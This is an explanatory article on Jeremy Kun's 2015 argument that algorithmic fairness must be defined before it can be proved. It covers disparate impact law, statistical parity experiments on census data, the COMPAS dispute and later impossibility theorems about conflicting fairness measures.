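# Jeremy Kun on defining fairness mathematically and the role of mathematicians

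## Summer 2015, when Kun argued that fairness must be defined before it can be proved

Jeremy Kun is a mathematician and software engineer who writes Math ∩ Programming, a blog about mathematics for programmers. *Do big data algorithms discriminate?*, the World Economic Forum's reprint of one of the articles discussed here, describes Kun in its author line as a PhD student in mathematics at the University of Illinois at Chicago. After the doctorate, Kun spent almost two years at a Bitcoin startup and five years working on supply-chain planning for Google's data centres. Kun is now a staff software engineer at Google and has worked since 2023 on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

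In the summer of 2015 Kun published two short pieces on algorithms and discrimination: a blog post on July 13 and, a month later, *Big data algorithms can discriminate, and it's not clear what to do* (2015) in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Across the two, he argued that people who deploy an algorithm that makes decisions about others should be able to prove that it does not discriminate. Such a proof needs a definition of fairness, and in 2015 there was no generally agreed definition. Kun did not make the much stronger claim that no definition could ever be good enough, and his argument does not depend on it.

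### Classifiers and the 80% rule

Most of the algorithms in question are classifiers. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past data, that gives each person one of two labels, such as loan or no loan. The past outcomes in the data are called training labels. Suppose a company has ten years of job applications and a record of which applicants its managers hired. Software looks for a pattern that links the applications to the hiring decisions and applies it to new applicants. If the managers passed over good women, the training labels reflect that, and a classifier that reproduces the labels accurately will go on passing over women.

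Women in this example are a protected group, meaning a group, defined by a trait such as race or sex, that the law protects from discrimination or the analyst wants to protect. US law forbids intentional discrimination, but under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful even without intent if it falls disproportionately on a protected group. The best-known test of disproportion is the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the classifier picks 100 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent, so the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. Federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. If the classifier had picked 41 women, the ratio would have been 82 percent, and the agencies would generally not have treated the result as such evidence.

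### Why leaving race out is not enough

Kun's July post starts from the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), the report of a 90-day review that President Obama requested from his counselor John Podesta in January 2014. Kun summarizes it, in his own words, as a warning that algorithms can facilitate illegal discrimination. The review group wrote of "new forms of discrimination and predatory practices" and worried about lenders who might "digitally redline" unwanted customers. It asked the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to build the technical expertise to identify practices with a discriminatory impact, but the recommendation included no test for deciding when an impact counts as discriminatory.

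Kun's first case is about advertising. A bank wants people to take high-interest loans, and an algorithm trained on past clicks chooses which ad each visitor to a website sees, to get the most clicks. Poor and less educated people, often from racial minorities, have historically responded to predatory loan ads more than others have. An algorithm that only maximises clicks may therefore end up aiming those ads at black visitors, even if nobody at the bank thought about race, and those visitors then miss the chance of a fair loan.

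Google's autocomplete is a less clear-cut example. Kun describes such features as roughly a tally of past searches, and in 2015 Google's suggested "going to hell?" as the end of a question about transgender people. This is a good illustration of Kun's point that a neutral procedure passes on whatever prejudice is in its data. But autocomplete does not refuse anyone a loan or a job, or sort people into two labels, so a definition of fairness for classifiers might not cover it.

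Kun's main example comes from Chicago, where the police worked with Miles Wernick, a professor of electrical engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology, to generate a "heat list" of the 400 people they claimed were most likely to commit a violent crime. Knight Science Journalism, in a review of press coverage of the system, retells how an officer who had a folder on one listed man told him that he could be killed, as his best friend had been. The man had several arrests but only one minor conviction. Wernick defended the algorithm by saying that it did not use "any racial, neighborhood, or other such information". Brett Goldstein, a former Chicago policeman who had deployed a separate "heat map" of places in 2010, said much the same of his program, which he described as a matter of "multi-variable equations".

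Kun replies that the whole purpose of data mining is to discover hidden correlations, and that race can be one of its discoveries. A single correlated feature can be enough. Suppose 500 members of a protected group and 500 other people apply for loans in a city with two districts. Of the protected group, 450 live in the east; of the others, 450 live in the west. The lender deletes the race column, and the classifier learns to approve applicants from the west and refuse those from the east. It approves 10 percent of the protected group and 90 percent of the others. If Wernick's algorithm really had no neighbourhood data, it lacked this proxy, but arrest histories and social ties can also act as proxies for race. Kun adds that where race correlates with crime in the data, an algorithm that learns race "is actually doing exactly what it is designed to do".

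The training labels were a further problem in Chicago. Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights, pointed out that when police arrest many people already on the list, those police statistics may mean that the list predicts wrongdoing or merely that it predicts police raids. Upturn analysed later data and found almost 400,000 people on the list, nearly 290,000 of whom had scores that the police said would bring more scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in a person's score. That finding is compatible with what Wernick said about inputs, but it doesn't show how the scores differed across racial groups, which is what Kun was asking about.

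Kun takes another failure from Moritz Hardt, then a researcher at Google, who called it sample size disparity. It can occur even when the training labels contain no prejudice, because most learning algorithms reduce total error and a small group contributes little to the total. Kun gives the example of a classifier that is 85 percent accurate on US participants but wrong about every black participant. Among 1,000 people, 130 of them black (close to the share in the US population), such a classifier could get all 130 wrong and 20 of the other 870. Its 150 errors would leave it 85 percent accurate overall, even though it was about 98 percent accurate for the 870 and always wrong for the 130. A second classifier that got 100 of the 130 right but made 140 errors among the rest would have 170 errors and 83 percent accuracy, so an algorithm that minimises total error would produce the first.

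Zero accuracy is an extreme case. If a rule with two labels is wrong about everyone in a group, swapping its labels for that group would make it perfect, so real cases will be milder. They will also be harder to spot from the overall accuracy.

### Who owes the proof

Bias can enter through the data or through the designer's own exploration of the data, and deleting a column prevents neither. Kun therefore concludes that the burden of proof "is (or should be!) on the practitioner", and that Wernick should "prove mathematically that the policing algorithm does not discriminate".

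If Wernick's defence fails, the question of discrimination is open, but that alone does not mean Wernick has to settle it. The better support for Kun's view, most of it in the August article, is the practical point that outsiders cannot check the algorithms. When someone filed a Freedom of Information request, the Chicago police withheld both the algorithms and the list, citing a threat to officers and to the people listed. Kun says companies keep their data and algorithms private because they fear being called racist or sexist, or fear that a competitor will steal something valuable. That leaves whoever runs the system as the only party able to prove anything about it.

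After Google's software tagged photographs of black people as apes, Kun doubted that even its designer could say whether the data, the learning algorithm or some obscure adjustment had caused the error. That difficulty is a reason to demand a proof of fairness, but also to suspect that nobody could supply one.

US employment law divides the burden differently from Kun, who would have the practitioner go first, before anybody has sued. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on the main federal employment discrimination statute, sets out three steps. The person suing must first demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still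 win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

### No agreed definition, in law or in mathematics

Kun immediately calls this demand "a bit naive", because there is no agreement on what Wernick would have to prove. Kun first looks to the law, where disparate impact concerns "disproportionately adverse" effects. Kun says the 80% rule defines "disproportionate" precisely, "but this is somehow not enforced as stated".

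Kun misread the four-fifths rule, which has exceptions in both directions. Under guidelines that the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies, agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. If an employer selects 50 percent of 10,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 90 percent, well above the threshold, but the gap is about seven standard errors wide, too large to be explained by chance. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer hires three of ten men and one of five women, the ratio is 67 percent, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 133 percent.

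Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California guidance of 1972, where by one participant's account 80 percent was a compromise between people who wanted 70 and people who wanted 90. It served as a quick screen for officials who could not run statistical tests on every complaint. The federal agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition", and courts give more weight to significance tests. The plaintiff in a disparate impact case has to show a disparity between groups, but Kun thought that these cases usually depend on whether one individual was treated unfairly, since an individual files the suit.

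Even so, the law remains a poor source of definitions. If anything, this helps Kun's case, since the one precise number he had credited to the law is an administrative convenience. The later steps of the test are no more precise. Title VII does not define "business necessity", and Kun reports an argument by Solon Barocas, then a postdoc at Princeton, and Andrew Selbst, then a law clerk, that this defence could make the rule ineffective, because an employer could plead it even for a blatantly racist hiring algorithm that was only mildly successful at predicting job performance. The 1978 guidelines partly support this worry, since they allow an employer to validate a selection procedure by showing with data that it predicts important elements of job performance, which is what such an algorithm is designed to do. Kun's summary omits the third step, at which a plaintiff could still point to a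 less harmful algorithm that works equally well.

Kun wanted a standard that would not be "interpreted depending on the court majority", and events since have borne out his complaint, as federal agencies have changed their positions without any change by Congress to the statute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, which the mildly predictive algorithm of Barocas and Selbst would probably do. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But in August the Federal Trade Commission, one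 of the four agencies the White House had turned to in 2014, gave up disparate impact cases altogether, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

There was no agreed mathematical definition either. In the August article, Kun says a definition should model biased decisions "in any setting and for any subgroup", not just in hiring or between the sexes. Kun then describes a difficulty for any definition, using an algorithm that fills ten jobs by lottery from a pool of 60 men and 40 women. Everyone has a one-in-ten chance, and over many lotteries men and women get jobs in proportion to their shares of the pool. Kun says this is as fair as possible to groups but as unfair as possible to individuals,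 because the most talented applicant loses nine times out of ten. Hiring on qualifications alone would remove the unfairness to individuals but, in Kun's view, reinforce existing hiring gaps.

Kun wrote that "nobody knows if these two concepts are inherently at odds", or whether one definition could reasonably capture both. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft Research, had been studying the relation between them with colleagues and, by Kun's account, admitted to having only begun to understand it. Theorems about conflicts between particular fairness measures came the following year.

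The lottery is a slightly awkward example of Kun's point. Researchers usually take individual fairness to mean that a rule treats people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. A lottery does that perfectly, since it treats everybody the same. The objection to Kun's lottery is that it ignores merit by treating very different applicants alike. The passage therefore involves at least three ideas but names only two, which rather supports Kun's view that the subject needed definitions.

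### What Kun asks, and of whom

Kun asks the people who build and deploy these systems to prove that they do not discriminate. He gives the job of defining fairness to computer scientists and mathematicians, including himself and his blog's readers. From their perspective, he writes, "the central obstacle" is that "we don't have a good definition of fairness". He warns that even with a definition, modifying existing learning algorithms to satisfy it would be hard because so many of them are opaque.

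At a workshop on fairness in machine learning that summer, a panel of experts had struggled to name any easy gains. Kun's most modest request was for companies to start sharing data with researchers, because without well-understood benchmarks nobody could evaluate the "fair" algorithms that were beginning to appear.

Kun complains that industry professionals "effectively shed accountability" when they defer to algorithms they poorly understand, and that not asking questions is the easy and dangerous course. This implies that programmers should ask questions, but Kun doesn't say in either text what ordinary programmers should do if the answers are bad, such as whether to refuse the work or report it. He also doesn't ask Congress or the courts for anything, though he calls discrimination law, at worst, "a mess".

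### Whether fairness needs a formula

A lawyer might answer that courts have long enforced vague standards. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the 1971 case that brought disparate impact into employment law, the Supreme Court did not need a theorem to strike down a high-school diploma requirement and an intelligence test that had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees and were not significantly related to job performance. On this view, the looseness that Kun deplores is useful because it lets a judge fit the standard to the facts. Watkins and Chen give the example of deciding whether women are underrepresented among firefighters in Brooklyn. Someone has to choose either Brooklyn or all of New York City as the comparison, and there is no formula for that choice.

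Kun could reply that a court gives a verdict after the harm, whereas he wants a guarantee before deployment. An engineer deciding whether to release a classifier cannot wait for a judge to weigh its effects. The engineer needs a condition to check against the classifier and its data, and a standard that takes its meaning case by case does not supply one. Kun never sets out this reply at such length, but he does use the word "guarantee" in the July post.

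People do sometimes prevent unfairness without defining it, though, and the Executive Office of the President described a case. Boston had developed Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in residents' phones to report potholes. Before launch, its developers noticed that the poor and the elderly were less likely to carry smartphones, so the reports would steer repairs towards wealthier neighbourhoods. They gave the app first to city road inspectors, who cover every part of the city equally. Kun, too, could see that the loan ads were unfair without first defining fairness. But without a definition, neither Kun nor the Boston team could have proved that no unfairness remained, and Kun wanted such a proof from Wernick. Kun's argument is sound for certifying fairness, but it has little force against somebody who only wants to find and fix particular wrongs.

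Even a certificate may not need a definition of fairness that everyone accepts. A practitioner could prove that a classifier meets one stated condition and leave others to dispute whether that condition amounts to fairness. One such condition is statistical parity, under which members of the protected group receive the favourable label at about the same rate as everyone else. Kun was already working roughly this way. Two days before the July post, he had given a workshop talk on changes to AdaBoost, a standard learning algorithm, that "seem to make it more fair", a phrase that has meaning only once one has picked a measure of fairness.

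## Late 2015 and 2016, when Kun tested one definition and found it too weak

In October 2015 Kun published a second blog post on fairness, about a definition called statistical parity. He presented the post as exploratory because no definition of fairness was yet as widely accepted as, say, that of a secure random number generator. He tried statistical parity on census data and listed its flaws, then ran experiments with two colleagues that showed how easily a bad algorithm could satisfy it.

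### The definition

Kun's example is a bank that may be prejudiced against people who dye their hair teal. Let S be the teal-haired people in the population, and let D be a probability distribution describing who comes up for a decision, since some people never apply for loans. A classifier h gives each person x the label 1 (a loan) or −1 (no loan), possibly with some randomness. Its bias is

bias = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x outside S] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in S].

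If the bank lends to 18 percent of teal-haired applicants and 30 percent of the others, the bias is 0.12. A negative number would mean the bank favours teal-haired applicants. The classifier has statistical parity up to ε if the bias, ignoring its sign, is below ε. This definition is the two-label case of one that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

Kun wrote a short program to compute the bias and ran it on the Census Income dataset, often called Adult, which records whether each of 48,842 American adults earned more than $50,000 in the mid-1990s. In the training data, the labels had a bias of 0.1963 against women before any classifier had learned from them. The bias was 0.1582 against divorced people and −0.0256 for Asian people, which means the labels slightly favoured them.

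He then made up a useless classifier that predicts a high income only for people born in India. It misses nearly everyone who earned more than $50,000, yet its bias against women is only 0.003. One reason is that it gives the favourable label to just 0.3 percent of people, so the rates for men and women can't differ by much. Kun's figures imply that it picks about 0.41 percent of the men and 0.10 percent of the women. The women's rate is about a quarter of the men's, so the classifier would fail the four-fifths rule badly. Kun calls his measure the statistical equivalent of adverse impact, but he subtracts one rate from the other, while the agencies divide them, and the two methods can give very different results when few people are selected.

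### What Kun held against it

A bank can satisfy parity no matter which teal-haired applicants it picks. If the training labels record past discrimination, moving a classifier towards parity will lower its accuracy on those labels, but we can't tell from that drop whether the people who gained loans were the ones who had been wrongly refused. Kun thought that finding out would take knowledge of lending, which is outside machine learning.

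Teal-haired people may also really be worse credit risks, in which case requiring parity would mean ignoring that difference. Kun answers that if society has decided to protect them regardless, parity is correct because of that decision, and the algorithm designer only has to prove that the algorithm achieves it. This position is coherent, but it leaves the choice of definition to lawmakers, whereas in July Kun had given that job to mathematicians and computer scientists.

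His last objection is that a hostile bank could game the criterion. Dwork and her coauthors had listed six "evils", and Kun picked two.

The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose 100 teal-haired people and 1,000 others apply for loans. The bank lends to the 300 best risks among the others and to the 30 teal-haired applicants least likely to repay. It approves 30 percent of each group, so the bias is zero. When most of the 30 default, the bank has a record that seems to justify refusing teal-haired people in future. Dwork and colleagues point out that this can happen without malice, since a bank that picks members of the group at random but chooses everyone else carefully will also build up a bad record for the group. They mention firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews, but which take less care to invite the strongest ones.

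The other is reverse tokenism. The bank refuses Martha, an excellent applicant with ordinary hair, so that whenever a teal-haired person complains, it can argue that they have no case because someone as good as Martha was also turned down. In the example above, refusing Martha lowers the rate for other applicants from 30 to 29.9 percent, which would make a bank already biased against teal hair look very slightly fairer.

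Kun concluded that a good definition should withstand some deliberate manipulation. He admitted that nobody had formalised these two tricks and that it was unclear how vulnerable existing algorithms were to them. Many learning algorithms barely react to a change in one person's label. He also mentioned Dwork's own proposal, individual fairness, but saved it for a later post. He judged parity too weak and left open whether somebody could find a better definition.

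### Moving the boundary, or flipping coins

Kun had already been experimenting. *Fair boosting*, a case study on the census data, compared four variants of AdaBoost, which combines many crude rules into a weighted vote. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016) extended the work to two other standard algorithms, support vector machines and logistic regression, and to more data.

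Fish, Kun and Lelkes began by assuming that any gap between the sexes in the labels is bias to be removed, which sets aside one of Kun's worries. They mention the argument that men earn more partly because they work longer hours on average, but assume that nothing of the kind applies.

Their method, the shifted decision boundary, uses the confidence score that many classifiers produce along with a label. With AdaBoost, the confidence is the weighted average of the votes, which runs from −1 (every rule votes against) to 1 (every rule votes in favour). Normally the classifier accepts anyone above zero. The modified classifier accepts members of the protected group whose confidence is at least −λ and treats everyone else as before. If λ is 0.2, a woman at −0.15 is accepted and a woman at −0.5 is still rejected. The algorithm picks the λ that gives parity with the fewest errors.

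The method starts with the least confident rejections because they are the most likely to be mistakes. On the census data, AdaBoost's wrong predictions clustered around zero confidence. For voting classifiers like AdaBoost, Fish and colleagues also proved a bound on the error for new data. The bound gets worse as the shift reaches women whom the classifier rejected confidently. The user can choose λ after training and see how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in bias.

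For comparison, they built a deliberately crude method called random relabelling. It takes each woman the classifier has rejected and accepts her with probability p, regardless of anything else about her. In the full census data, 30.38 percent of men and 10.93 percent of women have the positive label. If a classifier reproduced those labels exactly, it would reject 89.07 percent of women, and matching the men's rate would require raising the women's rate by 19.45 points. That gives p = 0.1945 / 0.8907, or about 0.22. This method is a careless form of the self-fulfilling prophecy and resembles the hiring lottery in Kun's August article.

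Exact parity also limits accuracy. Flipping at that rate would change the labels of about 3,150 of the 16,192 women, or 6.4 percent of everyone in the dataset, and each change would count as an error. No classifier with exact parity can make fewer errors than that, so its accuracy here can't exceed about 93.6 percent. A classifier that starts at 85 percent could in principle improve in both accuracy and parity, although Kun's October post says that parity necessarily reduces accuracy when the labels are biased.

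In practice, accuracy fell. Fish and colleagues could not get the code for earlier methods, so they compared their results with the published figures. One of these methods, learning fair representations, re-encodes the data to hide group membership. Another is a decision tree designed to avoid discrimination.

| Method, on the census data | Error | Bias against women |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unmodified | 14.8% | 0.197 |
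| Logistic regression, random flipping | 20.8% | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression, shifted boundary | 18.0% | 0.006 |
| Learning fair representations | 23.0% | 0.002 |
| Discrimination-aware decision tree | 16.0% | 0.009 |

Random flipping reached almost the same bias as learning fair representations, a serious method from the literature, and made fewer errors. Anyone who judged the two by bias and error alone would have to prefer random flipping.

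The shifted boundary did better than random flipping, apparently because more of the women it newly accepted had earned more than $50,000. Removing a bias of 0.19 means accepting enough previously rejected women to make up about 19 percent of all women, or some 6 percent of the people in the data. Random flipping raised the error by 6.0 points, so nearly all the women it accepted had earned $50,000 or less. The shifted boundary accepted a similar number but raised the error by only 3.2 points, which implies that about a quarter of them had earned more than $50,000.

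The decision tree had a lower error than either, with a bias close to zero. Fish and colleagues answer that its bias varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and that their method's bias was at least ten times steadier. Their detailed results don't support the tenfold claim, since the standard deviations they report for the shifted boundary on the census data run from 0.007 to 0.011.

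### A test with known victims

Since bias and error could not distinguish a sensible method from a silly one, Fish and colleagues proposed a third measure, resilience to random bias. Nobody knows which labels discrimination has corrupted, a problem Kun had raised in October, so they corrupt some labels themselves.

They toss a coin for each person in the data and record the result as a new feature, which is therefore unrelated to income. People with one of the two results form an artificial protected group. The researchers then change each positive label in that group to negative with some probability, 0.2 in the experiments, and train the algorithm on the altered labels. The algorithm's resilience is the share of the group's originally positive members that it labels positive.

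For logistic regression on the census data, resilience was 0.465 for the unmodified classifier, 0.470 with random flipping and 0.540 with the shifted boundary. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so only the shifted boundary made a clear difference. That classifier still missed 46 percent of the people it should have found, partly because logistic regression misses many high earners anyway.

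A classifier that gave everybody the favourable label would have a perfect resilience score of 1, so resilience is only informative alongside error, which is how Fish and colleagues recommend using it. They also concede that real discrimination is rarely random. But they claim that random bias is a mild kind, and that an algorithm which cannot recover from it is unlikely to cope with anything worse. They offer resilience to random bias as a minimum requirement for fairness, one that may well not be enough.

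The results were weaker on a second dataset, the German credit data, which covers 1,000 people. Fish and colleagues treated those under 25 as the protected group. Good credit risks made up 59 percent of the younger group and 72 percent of the rest. With logistic regression, random flipping had an error of 26.6 percent and a resilience of 0.856, while the shifted boundary had an error of 26.9 percent and a resilience of 0.869. These differences were well within the noise. With AdaBoost, random flipping even had a lower error than the unmodified classifier. Fish and colleagues thought the dataset was too small to support a conclusion. They were probably right, but that means the evidence for their new measure comes mostly from the census data.

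### Later proofs, and a worn-out dataset

Theoretical support for separate boundaries soon followed in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which studied decisions to detain defendants before trial. Under parity, a judge must detain the same share of each racial group. Given that share, the judge prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people within each group, which amounts to a separate cutoff for each. Without the constraint, the best rule is a single cutoff for everyone, so parity generally means preventing less crime.

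Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that separate cutoffs are also best for accuracy, even if the law requires only approximate parity or a minimum ratio like 80 percent. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extended the result to a wide class of fairness measures and listed the 2016 method among those that set a cutoff for each group. They also proved that accuracy falls faster as disparity gets closer to zero.

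These theorems support the idea behind the shifted boundary but don't quite show that the method is optimal. The best rule usually accepts the strongest rejected members of the disadvantaged group and rejects the weakest accepted members of the other group, whereas Fish and colleagues did only the former. The proofs also assume that the true probabilities are known, and they define accuracy as agreement with the labels. If the labels reflect discrimination, the "optimal" rule still agrees with them as far as parity allows.

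*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the census dataset to a 1994 government survey and counted more than 300 papers on fairness that had used it. Its main criticism was of the $50,000 income threshold. Median income that year was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 89th percentile for women, so a classifier can be right about most women by predicting that they all earn less. A standard logistic regression was 85 percent accurate overall and 92.7 percent accurate for women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, enforcing parity reduced accuracy considerably more. The 3.2-point loss from the shifted boundary in 2016 may therefore be due as much to the choice of $50,000 as to the method. Ding and colleagues released replacement data, including an income task with over 1.6 million records, and found that the effects of fairness methods varied greatly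 from state to state.

Researchers still use the old census and German credit data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, returned to AdaBoost and tested their method on both. AdaBoost trains its rules one after another, each time giving more weight to people the earlier rules got wrong. Asiaee and Aryan adjust those weights before each round to balance the groups, and prove how much the adjustment can slow learning. On the census data, they cut the gap between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified from 0.185 to 0.029, while accuracy fell from 85.4 to 80.4 percent.

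They say that they guarantee balanced training weights but not a fair classifier. Their guarantee about learning applies only if each rule's advantage over guessing exceeds the "fairness cost" of the adjustment. In the census run they examine most closely, the advantage averaged 0.133 and the cost 0.326, so the theorem doesn't apply. The proof is about a training procedure, whereas Kun had asked a decade earlier for proofs that a deployed algorithm does not discriminate.

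### Deciding by group

Using the shifted boundary requires knowing whether an applicant is a woman and treating her differently from a man with the same score. Many people would call that discrimination. In US employment, it also conflicts with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

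Fish and colleagues reply by siding with Dwork. They take her central thesis to be that knowing the protected feature helps to promote fairness. Dwork and her coauthors give an example in which the most talented students in one community go into engineering while the most talented in another go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership when recruiting economists from both communities will get the wrong people from the first, even if the numbers satisfy parity.

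This is a good argument against blindness, but it only partly supports the shifted boundary. The employer in the example uses group membership to judge talent more accurately, while the shifted boundary uses it to equalise rates. The "awareness" in Dwork's title refers to knowing how similar two people are for the task at hand. The part of the same work on affirmative action offers closer support. There, Dwork and her coauthors impose parity and relax the demand for similar treatment between groups while keeping it within each group.

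Lipton and colleagues add a more practical reply, that the blind alternatives are often worse. They studied methods that use sex during training but not when making decisions. In their simulated hiring data, past employers had cared only about work experience, men had more experience, and women tended to have longer hair. To equalise hiring rates without looking at sex, the algorithm learned to reward long hair. It turned down some short-haired women whom the original classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men instead. The shifted boundary only turns women's rejections into acceptances, so it cannot turn down a woman whom the original classifier would have hired.

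Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derived a rule that can be applied without asking for an applicant's sex. Like the shifted boundary, it tends to change decisions in which the classifier has little confidence, but it can estimate group membership from the applicant's other features. An applicant's chances then depend partly on how strongly those features suggest that she is a woman.

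## After 2016, when theorems showed that fairness measures conflict

Kun had tested a single measure of fairness. In 2016, a dispute about a tool for courts drew attention to several others and to how they can conflict.

The tool was Northpointe's COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports as its main finding that the tool's mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white ones. Among those who did, it had missed 28 percent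 of black defendants and 48 percent of white ones.

Northpointe replied that, of the people COMPAS had flagged, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own table, the shares were 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white ones.

Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend, while Northpointe grouped them by what COMPAS had predicted. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting it lowers the reoffending rates in Northpointe's comparison but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

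### Why the two comparisons disagreed

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two findings. It involves four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that truly reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
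- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. In the first group, the tool flags 300 of the 500 people who reoffend. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 people who reoffend and 80 of the 800 who don't, a false positive rate of 10 percent.

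Suppose a court requires a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups. The tool may then wrongly flag only 50 people in the first group. If its PPV stays at 0.6, it can catch only 75 of the 500 reoffenders there, and its false negative rate rises to 85 percent. If it still catches 300, its PPV must rise to 0.86, well above the second group's. In both cases, equalising the false positive rate makes another measure unequal.

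The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because p/(1 − p) is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the tool never wrongly flags anyone, as with perfect prediction, because the PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If the positive predictive value and the false negative rate had been the same for both races, those base rates would have made the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders. The formula explains why some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable, but Northpointe could not use it to excuse all of the imbalance in COMPAS.

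Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of labels. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 should reoffend. The second is that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

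For the proof, let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it, so (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the group's base rate. This rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is y = 1, which makes x = 0, so the tool gives every reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0 and is a perfect predictor.

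When base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three fairness conditions without being useful. For example, it could give everyone the base rate as a score, which would not help a judge distinguish between defendants. Replacing the software with people would not avoid the conflict between the measures, because the theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates.

### What this does to Kun's argument

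Kun claimed in 2015 that nobody had agreed on a definition of fairness. These impossibility results give one reason why agreement is hard, because they show that several reasonable measures cannot all hold at once outside the special cases. They don't rule out a good enough definition. Someone who thinks fairness means only equal false positive rates, for example, can still accept the proofs.

The theorems weaken the hope that a proof would settle disputes about fairness. Northpointe could have met Kun's demand by proving that COMPAS had equal predictive value for both races, and ProPublica would still have objected. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Mathematicians can work out which measures are compatible, but a court would still have to decide which to give up.

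The theorems also leave open Kun's question of whether fairness to groups conflicts with fairness to individuals, because every condition above compares one group's average with another's.

### Individuals against groups

Dwork and colleagues had partly answered that question before Kun asked it. Their version of individual fairness needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for the task at hand to 1 if they are completely unlike. A classifier M may use randomness, so M(x) is a set of probabilities for the labels that x could receive. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

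D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With two labels, D is just the difference between two people's chances. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent. An ordinary credit-score cutoff will usually fail, since two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 0 and 100 percent. A lottery always passes. Among all the rules that pass, the lender may pick whichever suits it best, and Dwork and colleagues showed how to find that rule efficiently.

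They also proved a limit on how far such a rule can depart from statistical parity. The gap between two groups' rates cannot exceed the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one group's mix of people into the other's, counting both how many people move and how far.

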